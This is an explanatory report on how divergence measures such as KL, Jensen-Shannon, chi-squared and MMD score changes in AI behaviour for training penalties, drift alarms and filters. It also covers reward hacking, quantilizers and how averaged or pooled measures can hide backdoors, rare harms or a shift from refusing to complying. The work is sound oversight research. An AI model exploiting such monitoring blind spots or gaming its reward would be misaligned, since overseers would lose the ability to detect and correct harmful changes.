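# Choosing a Divergence Measure for AI Oversight: What Each One Counts as Deviation

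## What a divergence measures and where AI overseers use one

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative. Statistics and information theory define dozens of divergences, and people who build or supervise AI systems use a handful of them to measure how far a system's behaviour has moved from behaviour they trust. Developers penalize a model for such movement during training. Operators watch for it after release, and some also score single inputs or outputs to find unusual ones. A change that is very large by one measure can be barely detectable by another, so whoever picks the measure also decides, knowingly or not, which changes get noticed.

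### A language model as a distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(x_T given everything before it)

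A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In this way, the model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, though there are too many to list. That distribution is the model's policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

The reference is the trusted or earlier distribution that the current one is compared against. In training, it is usually a frozen copy of the model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, say this is typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Lambert adds that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. After release, the reference is more often a record of behaviour, such as last month's traffic or an audited version's answers.

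We call the new distribution p and the reference q. Much of what follows depends on the density ratio p(x)/q(x). If the reference gives a reply a 1% chance and the new model gives it 4%, the ratio for that reply is 4.

### Measures built on the ratio

The best known divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It comes in two directions:

Reverse KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Forward KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

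Reverse KL averages over what the new model does, so it is large when the new model often does things that were rare under the reference. Forward KL averages over what the reference does, so it is large when the new model has largely stopped doing things the reference did often. Both range from zero to infinity. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.72.

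Both directions belong to a family called the f-divergences. Take a convex function f (one that curves upward) with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio, and average over the reference:

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

The function f assigns a penalty to each ratio. The penalty is zero at a ratio of 1, and the shape of f determines how steeply it rises on either side. With f(t) = t log t, the q outside f cancels the q in the denominator, which leaves Σ p log(p/q), the reverse KL. With f(t) = −log t, the formula gives the forward KL. Three other members of the family matter for oversight.

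The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two models answers. JS is the average amount of information that one answer provides about which model was chosen. It cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693 nats, because that is all the information in a fair coin flip.

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference:

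TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. This makes it the easiest of the measures to explain to a non-specialist. A total variation of 0.03 means that the probability of any class of responses, however defined, has changed by at most three percentage points.

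The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / q(x) = Σ p(x) [p(x)/q(x)] − 1

The useful form is the second, the average density ratio under the new distribution minus one. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, while reverse KL averages its logarithm, so a few outputs with huge ratios can dominate chi-squared. Chi-squared ranges from zero to infinity.

Published versions of these formulas differ by factors of two, so a threshold copied from one tool to another can be off by the same factor. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) uses a Jensen-Shannon divergence without the halves, which has a maximum of 2 log 2. A summary table in *f-PO* (2024) gives the Jensen-Shannon formula with the halves but lists the function f for the version without them. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary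 Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) omits the half from total variation, so the maximum is 2.

### Measures built on distance between outcomes

An f-divergence compares the probabilities of outcomes and ignores how similar the outcomes are. Suppose one model used to open its replies with "Certainly" and now opens them just as often with "Of course", while a second model has replaced "Certainly" with an insult. If the probabilities match, every f-divergence gives the two changes the same score.

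A second family, integral probability metrics, avoids this. These metrics use the difference between p and q, whereas f-divergences use their ratio, as *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Computing one involves fixing a class of test functions on the outcomes and finding the function whose average differs most between the two distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial measure in both families. Two other integral probability metrics use information about how outcomes relate to each other.

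The Wasserstein distance starts from a stated distance d(x, y) between outcomes:

W(p, q) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing p with q, of the average d(X, Y)

If p is a pile of earth and q is the shape it should have, W is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. W ranges from zero to the greatest distance between any two outcomes, and has no upper bound if those distances have none.

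The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two outcomes are:

MMD²(p, q) = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from p, and Y and Y′ from q. MMD is large when outcomes resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble outcomes from the other one. If the kernel's scores range from 0 to 1, MMD lies between 0 and √2. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) uses "characteristic" kernels, such as the Gaussian, for which MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A linear kernel lacks this property because it compares only averages.

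Someone has to choose d or k, and the choice matters for text because two sentences can have similar wording but very different meanings.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric? | If the new model does something to which the reference gives probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0 to ∞ | No | Infinite |
| Forward KL | 0 to ∞ | No | Can stay finite; infinite in the opposite case |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to log 2 | Yes | Finite |
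| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Finite |
| Chi-squared | 0 to ∞ | No | Infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0 to the greatest distance between outcomes | Yes | Finite if distances have a ceiling |
| MMD | 0 to √2 (kernel from 0 to 1) | Yes | Finite |

The last column follows the general definition in Go and colleagues, which adds a separate term for any probability the new distribution gives to outcomes that have zero probability under the reference. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a stricter convention and set every f-divergence to infinity in that case. The problem is mostly theoretical for language models because a standard model gives every text a nonzero probability, as Go and colleagues note. But a table of last month's behaviour counts by category can easily contain an empty row, and one new event in that row makes reverse KL infinite.

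### Which KL is the reverse one

In this report, reverse KL always means KL(new ‖ reference), with the new model first. Wu and colleagues use the name this way, as does Lambert for the usual training penalty. Other papers follow different conventions. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) calls the function t log t "KL" and −log t "reverse KL", whereas Wu and colleagues list −log t as forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) warns that its two names are swapped compared with Wikipedia's, and *f-PO* has a footnote about its unconventional order of arguments.

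The argument order in software can also cause mistakes. *KLDivLoss*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, takes an "input" and then a "target", and computes KL(target ‖ input). Somebody who copies the order in the textbook formula, passing the new model first and the reference second, gets the forward KL. Lambert's sample code passes the reference first for this reason. It is safer to check which distribution supplies the samples for the average than to rely on the name. If the samples come from the new model, the divergence is the reverse KL.

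### The penalty in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method for training a model on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that trains hard enough against it will find its mistakes. Lambert lists some results of pushing too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual protection is to subtract a charge for distance from the reference:

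maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The average is over prompts and the model's own responses. The penalty coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset one nat of divergence. Suppose β is 0.1 and each token in a 200-token response is about 10% more likely under the new policy than under the reference. The log ratio is then about 0.1 per token and about 20 for the whole response, so the penalty is about 2 points of reward.

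Most RLHF implementations in 2026 use this KL penalty, according to Lambert, though Wu and colleagues write the objective with an arbitrary f-divergence in its place. The training team chooses both the measure and β. The penalty grows with distance from the reference model instead of setting a fixed limit, and training settles where the added penalty would outweigh any further reward. With reverse KL, that point is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). Many teams also monitor training by plotting the KL, because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model.

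### The alarm on drift

The people responsible for a deployed system want to know whether its behaviour, or the traffic reaching it, has changed since they approved it. They keep a reference sample, collect a current one, compute a divergence between the two and compare the result with a threshold. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains that two samples from the same distribution should give a small MMD, so a value above the threshold is evidence that the distributions differ. Industrial tools often sort events into fixed categories and compute the population stability index, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL over those categories.

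Two samples from an unchanged system rarely match exactly, so the threshold has to allow for chance. A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the samples, splitting them at random into two groups and recomputing the divergence, many times over. The resulting values show how large a divergence chance alone produces. The alarm goes off if the original divergence is larger than 95% of them. If the system hasn't changed, a single test will raise a false alarm about one time in twenty.

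The company that runs the system, or an outside auditor, sets the measure and the threshold. After an alarm, which does not itself change the model, someone looks for the cause and may then repeat the safety tests or restore an earlier version.

### The score on a single item

Divergences compare distributions, so strictly speaking a filter can't compute one for a single prompt or reply. It can instead use a term from inside the average that defines a divergence such as KL. The simplest is −log q(x), which is high when the item is improbable under the reference. Another is the log ratio log [p(x)/q(x)]. Unlike KL, this can be negative, because a given reply can be less likely under the new model than under the old. If a distance or kernel is available, the filter can instead score how far the item lies from its nearest neighbours in the reference sample.

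The filter's operator chooses the score and the cut-off, usually by deciding how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. The filter blocks any item that scores above the cut-off or sends it to a reviewer, and lets the rest through.

These tools cannot replace one another. Suppose a support assistant refuses 1% of requests before an update and 3% after it. Over 10,000 requests, refusals rise from 100 to 300, and a drift alarm that counts refusals should catch the change. An item score probably would not, because each new refusal resembles the earlier ones. Now suppose a single reply in those 10,000 contains a stranger's password. A good item score might catch it, but the drift alarm almost certainly would not, because one reply shifts the shares by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The training penalty plays no part in either case, because it applies only before release.

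### The decisions in order

An overseer chooses the reference and the unit of comparison before choosing a measure. The unit can be single tokens, whole responses, actions, or categories of behaviour, and it limits which measures can be used. For example, reverse KL can't be used unmodified when some categories are empty.

The next step is to choose the measure. Liu and Gandy point out that changing the discrepancy changes the hypothesis being tested.

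The third choice is the estimator, which is needed because nobody can sum over all possible responses. A developer with access to both models can sample replies from the new one and average the log ratio, as Lambert describes. An outsider who sees only text lacks the probabilities this requires and may have to switch to a measure such as MMD that needs only samples.

Next is the threshold, or in training the coefficient β.

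The last step is to test the finished arrangement on cases with known answers. Two samples from the same unchanged system should rarely set off the alarm, and a deliberately planted change should set it off. A silent alarm is little evidence on its own that behaviour is unchanged, because the sample may have been too small. An overseer who needs positive evidence that an update left behaviour close to the reference needs an equivalence test, such as Liu and Gandy's. The overseer starts by assuming that the divergence is at least some margin θ, and rejects that assumption only if the data make it implausible. The overseer must also decide how large a θ is tolerable.

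## How each divergence scores the same change in behaviour

A tolerance of 0.05 means nothing unless the measure is specified, because the same change can score 0.0035 on one measure and 100 on another. If we sort responses into two classes by whether they show some behaviour, every sum in the definitions has only two terms and is short enough to do by hand. We write q for the share of responses that show the behaviour under the reference and p for the share under the new model.

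Suppose the reference shows a behaviour once in a million responses and the new model shows it once in a hundred. With q = 0.000001 and p = 0.01:

Reverse KL = 0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.0822 nats

Forward KL = 0.000001 × log(1/10,000) + 0.999999 × log(0.999999/0.99) = 0.0100 nats

Chi-squared = 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × (0.99/0.999999) − 1 = 99.98

The table repeats this calculation for three other changes. Its last column gives the largest density ratio of any outcome, which some methods control directly, though it is not an f-divergence.

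| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | Total variation | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A rare behaviour rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| (b) A safety warning falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.0035 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| (c) Two equally common phrasings become 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
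| (d) An outcome impossible under the reference appears in 1 response in 100 | ∞ | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.01 | ∞ | ∞ |

### Why harmless sharpening outscores a ten-thousandfold rise

The rare behaviour became 10,000 times more common, which gives a reverse KL of 0.082 nats. A new preference for one of two interchangeable phrasings gives 0.37 nats, more than four times as much. KL multiplies the logarithm of each probability ratio by the probability of the outcome. The rare behaviour has a log ratio of 9.2 but appears in only 1% of responses, while the favoured phrasing has a log ratio of just 0.59 but appears in 90%.

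Most of the other measures are worse in this respect. The phrasing change scores 29 times as high as the rare behaviour on JS, 40 times as high on total variation and 51 times as high on forward KL. Only chi-squared scores the rare behaviour higher, by a factor of more than 150, because it averages the ratio itself. A rising KL curve in a training log may therefore reflect little more than settled habits of style.

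The population stability index (PSI), which is used in industrial monitoring and adds the two KL figures, also scores the change in phrasing higher, at 0.88 against 0.092 for the rare behaviour. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, quotes the usual bands, in which a PSI below 0.10 is "little change" and 0.25 or more is "significant change, action required". Under these bands, the change in phrasing triggers an investigation but the ten-thousandfold rise in the rare behaviour does not. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give tighter bands that count 0.092 as moderate drift, but the change in phrasing still scores higher.

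The lost safety warning is even harder to detect. Its chi-squared score is about 0.01, since no outcome became much more likely and the average ratio barely moved. Forward KL is the most sensitive of the five here, at 0.082, but it still scores the phrasing change much higher. Swapping the arguments of chi-squared, so that it averages the inverse ratio over the reference, would raise the lost warning's score to about 100 and lower the rare behaviour's to 0.01. None of these formulas distinguishes a warning from a turn of phrase, so an overseer who cares about the difference has to specify it, for instance by putting warnings in their own category and monitoring it separately.

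The divergences also score larger changes very differently. In best-of-n sampling, a common alternative to further training, a developer draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives upper bounds on how far this moves the distribution. At n = 100, the bounds are 3.6 nats for reverse KL, 94 nats for forward KL, 49 for chi-squared and 0.945 for total variation. Forward KL is so large because responses that were ordinary under the reference almost disappear. If rewards have no ties, a response of median quality becomes more than 10²⁷ times rarer, because it is kept only when the other 99 draws all score lower.

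### Outcomes the reference never produces

When the new model does something that has zero probability under the reference, the density ratio is infinite, and the score depends on how fast f grows. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, writes any f-divergence as the sum of three terms. The first is the usual sum over outcomes that both distributions produce. The second is the total reference probability of outcomes that only the reference produces, times f(0). The third is the total probability, under the new model, of outcomes that only the new model produces, times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows.

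For reverse KL, f(t)/t is log t, which grows without bound, so any new outcome makes the total infinite however rare it is. Chi-squared behaves the same way. For forward KL the limit is zero, and the 0.010 in the table comes entirely from the slight drop in the probability of everything else. Forward KL becomes infinite when an outcome vanishes, because −log 0 is infinite. JS and total variation have finite rates for both new and vanished outcomes. A new outcome adds half of log 2, about 0.35, to JS for each unit of probability, so 1% of new behaviour adds 0.0035.

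Ba recommends JS as the default when some categories are small, because it stays defined when a count is zero. Sudjianto and Burakov also value its numerical stability but prefer PSI for monitoring, where they judge a missed drift to be worse than a false alarm. The same stability means that JS barely distinguishes a behaviour that used to occur once in a million responses from one that was supposed to be impossible. In the table, both score 0.0035 to four decimal places.

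Like total variation, JS reaches its maximum as soon as two distributions share no outcomes. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) point out in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* that moving one of the distributions further away then leaves JS unchanged, whereas the Wasserstein distance keeps growing.

Some operators keep reverse KL and replace each zero reference probability with a small number, which then affects the score. If a new outcome appears in 1% of responses and the analyst sets its reference probability to one in a million, reverse KL is 0.082 and chi-squared is 100. At one in a billion, they are 0.15 and 100,000. This arbitrary choice therefore affects chi-squared much more than reverse KL.

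### How far a fixed KL budget can raise a rare behaviour

The two-term calculation also answers a question about whole responses. Suppose a behaviour has total probability q under the reference, and a new policy raises it to p. The KL over all responses then splits exactly into three parts:

KL(new ‖ reference) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + p × K₁ + (1 − p) × K₂

K₁ is the KL between the two policies among responses that show the behaviour, and K₂ is the same quantity among the rest. Neither can be negative. Both are zero when the probability of every response that shows the behaviour is scaled up by the same factor and the probability of every other response is scaled down by another. The first two terms are therefore the smallest KL that can move the behaviour from q to p.

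When p is small and q much smaller, the cost is roughly p × [log(p/q) − 1]. It grows almost in proportion to p, the new rate, and depends only weakly on q, the rate at the start. Solving the exact formula for p gives the highest rate that each KL budget allows:

| Rate under the reference | Highest rate for 0.01 nats | For 0.1 nats | For 1 nat | Cost of making it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 nats |
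| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.3% | 16% | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% | 4.6 nats |

Under a 1-nat limit, making the reference a hundred times safer, from one failure in ten thousand to one in a million, only lowers the highest possible failure rate from 16% to 9.5%. The last column, log(1/q), is the divergence needed to show the behaviour every time. Training can produce larger divergences than these on long responses. An average of 20 nats per response, in line with the earlier 200-token example, would be more than enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour universal.

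Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for rewards with a ceiling, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL. A KL of 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of every behaviour within about 7 percentage points of where it was. This guarantee is somewhat useful for common behaviours but useless for those that should almost never happen, for which the two-outcome formula is the better choice.

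When reverse KL is applied as a penalty instead of a fixed budget, an extra reward of r multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.92 raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and an extra reward of 1.38 raises it to one in two. Extra rewards this large are most likely when the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

A KL limit permits this behaviour, though training may never find it. A penalty on average KL still restrains anything the model does often, but an overseer can't take a low KL as proof that rare harms stayed rare.

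### Capping the density ratio

An alternative is to limit the largest density ratio instead of an average. If no outcome may become more than M times as likely as it was under the reference, then for any cost c(x) that is never negative:

Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x) ≤ M × Σ q(x) c(x)

If the new policy makes no behaviour more than M times as likely as it is under the reference, its expected cost is at most M times the reference's. This holds even if the cost is unknown and isn't included in the reward. With M set to 100, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the new policy.

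Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a policy built around such a cap. It ranks everything the reference might do by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction s of the probability, and samples from what remains in the reference's own proportions. Each surviving action becomes 1/s times as likely, except that the action at the cut-off may be only partly kept and so rises by less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the resulting guarantee that sampling from the top 10% incurs at most ten times the cost of following the reference, and sampling from the top 1% at most a hundred times. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other policy does better by this standard. For any policy that takes only actions the reference might take, the unmodelled cost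 might fall entirely on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so that factor sets the worst case. If a policy takes an action that the reference never takes, its cost relative to the reference has no bound.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the cap at work. A reference model has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, with probability 0.49 each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack, with probability 0.02 and acceptability 0.4. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack narrowly scores best. Here is what different policies make of it:

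| Policy | Share of hacks | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Always the highest reward | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer beats the reference as long as the fraction it keeps is much larger than the hack's share. When it keeps only 2%, it no longer protects against the hack. The top-10% version has a reverse KL of 0.85 nats, and a policy constrained only by that KL could produce the hack in 39% of its responses, about twice the share the cap allows.

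Best-of-n sampling also caps the density ratio, though few people choose it for that reason. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, when rewards have no ties, the ratio is n × Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of reference responses that score no higher. F is at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds n. A bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reflects the same limit, since a response can be returned only if it appears among the n draws. If its reference probability is q, its new probability is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to about one in ten thousand, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. Best-of-100 has a KL of up to 3.6 nats, and a policy limited only by that KL could show the same behaviour in 31% of responses.

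That comparison is consistent with Balasundaram and Rameshwar's main theorem, that best-of-n and the best policy under a KL limit become alike as outputs get longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. The theorem measures likeness by KL divided by the number of tokens. It also assumes that the total reward is a sum of small local rewards, so one bad token can earn only one token's worth of bonus. For single-token outputs with no ties in reward, the two methods agree exactly only if the reward has a ceiling and its distribution falls off exponentially below it. The cap is useful when a reward model gives one rare response an outsized score, which neither case covers.

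Caps have weaknesses too. The largest ratio for the lost safety warning is 1.01, so a cap on rises would never restrict it. A quantilizer can remove any behaviour that the proxy reward ranks low, which makes its forward KL infinite. Caps are also awkward over many steps, because ratios multiply while KL adds. A cap of 10 on each of 200 tokens would allow a ratio of 10²⁰⁰ for the whole response. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when actions that are normal under the reference tend to have extremely high or low value.

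Carey adds that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its proxy reward. If the only limit is on how far the true value can fall short, then either plain imitation of the reference or plain maximisation has the better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards (Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball). In all three, an agent trained to maximise the proxy gamed it, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. A quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat simple imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applies. A likely reason is that the agents were neural networks trained on a limited set of recorded games, so they only approximated the policy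 in the theorem. Video Pinball had 380 recordings, which leaves about four in the top 1%.

### When the choice hardly matters

For small, evenly spread changes, most of these differences vanish. Expand f around a density ratio of 1:

f(t) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)(t − 1) + ½ f″(1)(t − 1)²

Then average over the reference. The first term is zero by definition. The second averages to zero because both distributions sum to 1. The average of (t − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, which leaves

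D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) × χ²

*Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) gives this result for any f that is smooth at 1 with a positive second derivative there, and adds that such divergences become symmetric at close range. The direction of KL stops mattering, in other words. The second derivative is 1 for both directions of KL, 2 for PSI and ¼ for JS, so the multiples of chi-squared are ½, 1 and ⅛. (*On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) has ½ as the second derivative for JS, because it omits the halves from the definition.)

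The next table shows each score divided by the chi-squared score, for a choice of phrasing that moves from 50/50 to 51/49 and for two of the earlier changes.

| Measure | Predicted multiple | 50/50 to 51/49 | 50/50 to 90/10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.58 | 0.0008 |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
| PSI | 1 | 1.000 | 1.37 | 0.0009 |
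| JS | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |

The approximation is excellent for the slight shift, rough for the 90/10 split and useless for the rare behaviour. The slight shift and the rare behaviour have the same total variation, 0.01, so the amount of probability that moves doesn't determine how accurate the approximation is. According to a theorem in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), the largest density ratio has to approach 1. A one-point rise from 50% gives a ratio of 1.02, while the same rise from one in a million gives a ratio of about 10,000.

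Total variation is the exception because its f has a corner at 1 and no second derivative there. It shrinks in proportion to the change, while the smooth measures shrink with the square of the change. Halving a small shift therefore halves total variation but cuts KL to about a quarter. Half of chi-squared only approximates KL, and *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) warns against using it as an upper limit. For the 90/10 split, reverse KL is 0.37, but half of chi-squared is only 0.32. The full chi-squared is an upper limit for KL in the same direction.

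The rule that KL is about half of chi-squared for small changes is useful for catching mistakes. In one of Ba's examples, a chatbot's prompts fall into five categories whose shares move from 25, 20, 20, 20 and 15% to 40, 25, 17, 11 and 7%. Ba compares KL with the Rényi divergence of order two, which is log(1 + χ²), and reports 0.0284 nats for KL and 0.174 for Rényi. Chi-squared here is 0.190, so KL should be near 0.095, and summing the five terms gives 0.097. Ba attributes the gap between the two measures to Rényi's greater weight on small categories, but with the corrected KL, most of the gap is the factor of two that separates the measures for small changes.

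The same factors apply to thresholds. A team that switches from KL to JS but keeps its old alarm level makes the alarm about four times less sensitive to small shifts. After rescaling, the measures detect diffuse drift almost equally well. In Ba's simulation, with five categories and 1,000 observations on each side, a drift of 0.02 nats set off the KL test in 68.1% of runs and the Rényi test in 68.3%. When the drift was concentrated on a category with a 5% share, it set off the KL test in 15.6% of runs and the Rényi test in 31.2%. This is decent evidence that the choice matters for rarer categories, but weaker evidence for any particular choice, since Ba's written recommendation for such cases is Rényi of order one half.

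Someone watching for small shifts among common categories can use whichever smooth f-divergence is easiest to estimate and explain. The choice matters when some probability ratios are large or when one distribution produces outcomes that the other never does. It also matters when some substitutions are worse than others, which no f-divergence can take into account.

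## Choosing the reference model and the unit of comparison

A divergence compares two distributions, which the overseer has to choose. The choice of reference model, prompts and unit of comparison can change the score by a factor of ten or even ten thousand, whichever measure the overseer uses.

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose an operator compares an assistant's behaviour each month with the month before, and one unwanted behaviour doubles every month, rising from 0.1% of responses to 6.4% in six months. The table gives the reverse KL in nats.

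| Month | Share of responses | Against the previous month | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0016 | 0.0097 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.0031 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.0063 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 0.013 | 0.21 |

An alarm set at 0.02 nats never goes off if the reference is the previous month's model, but it goes off in month four if the reference is the original. Adding up the monthly scores doesn't help much, because they total only 0.025 nats, about an eighth of the divergence from the original.

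Divergence from a fixed reference tends to grow even when nothing is wrong, because users and products change, and eventually the alarm is always on. It makes sense to keep both references, the recent one to detect sudden faults and the audited one to detect slow drift, and to replace the audited one only after another audit.

Training teams sometimes deliberately change the reference model during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that without these updates, the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs and almost stop the model from changing.

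Resetting the reference model to the current policy weakens the penalty. Under a reverse KL penalty, the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β). If training reaches that policy before every reset, k rounds reweight the original model by exp(k × reward/β), the same as a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/k. If β is 0.1 and a behaviour earns 0.1 more reward than the alternatives, one round multiplies its odds by 2.7. Ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000, enough to raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%.

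In practice, resets do more than weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a fixed reference whose coefficient falls to β/i in round i, so that both have the same optimum in theory. The falling coefficient did better than a constant one but not as well as resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round. That is a good reason to use resets, but after each one, the KL on the training plot measures only how far the model has moved since then. A team that resets, or that uses a running average of past weights as its reference, should also log the KL to the original model.

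### Which prompts to average over

The RLHF penalty averages KL over a distribution of prompts, and so do most reports of how far a model has moved. Suppose a new model matches the reference except on one prompt in 10,000, where it always does something that the reference does once in a million responses. The KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.0014 averaged over all prompts, which is less than the month-three score in the table above. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have a 90% chance of missing all the affected ones. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, would produce this kind of pattern.

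The best protection against a misleading average is to choose prompt sets for the risks that matter and report each set separately. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety training method for reasoning models, does this. Its trained model has a high KL from the base model throughout the response on safety prompts and a very low KL on general prompts, as intended. An average over everyday traffic would be close to the low figure, and would look much the same if the change on safety prompts had been harmful.

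Pooling the outputs is worse than averaging the divergences, because opposite changes can cancel. Suppose an assistant receives 500 dangerous requests and 9,500 ordinary ones. Before an update, it refuses 400 of the dangerous requests and 100 of the ordinary ones. After the update, it refuses 100 of the dangerous requests and 400 of the ordinary ones. The overall refusal rate is 5% both times, so every divergence between the pooled rates is zero. But the refusal rate for dangerous requests has fallen from 80% to 20%, which is a reverse KL of 0.83 nats.

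Pooled rates can also change when the model hasn't, because users start asking different things. Sending the same prompts to both versions avoids this, but it can only reveal changes on prompts that somebody thought to include.

### Tokens or whole responses

Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over the new model's responses gives the chain rule:

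KL(response) = average over the new model's responses of Σₜ KL(new ‖ reference, for token t given the text before it)

The "text before it" is text that the new model wrote. The chain rule lets training code penalise divergence one token at a time and still penalise the divergence of the whole response. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training code usually applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and the KL penalty at each token.

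Dividing the sum by the length of the response can make a dangerous change look smaller than a slight change in wording. Suppose the reference refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, and the first token determines whether it refuses. The new model complies 90% of the time but, given the same first token, continues exactly as the reference would. The first token then contributes 5.9 nats and the others contribute nothing. The average is 0.012 nats per token in a 500-token response and 0.0012 in a 5,000-token response. A model that still refuses, but with slightly different wording that adds 0.02 nats at every token, has a higher average at both lengths.

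The total doesn't shrink as the response gets longer, but over 500 tokens the new wording adds up to 10 nats, more than the switch from refusing to complying. An overseer who has the token probabilities should therefore check the largest single-token values as well as the total.

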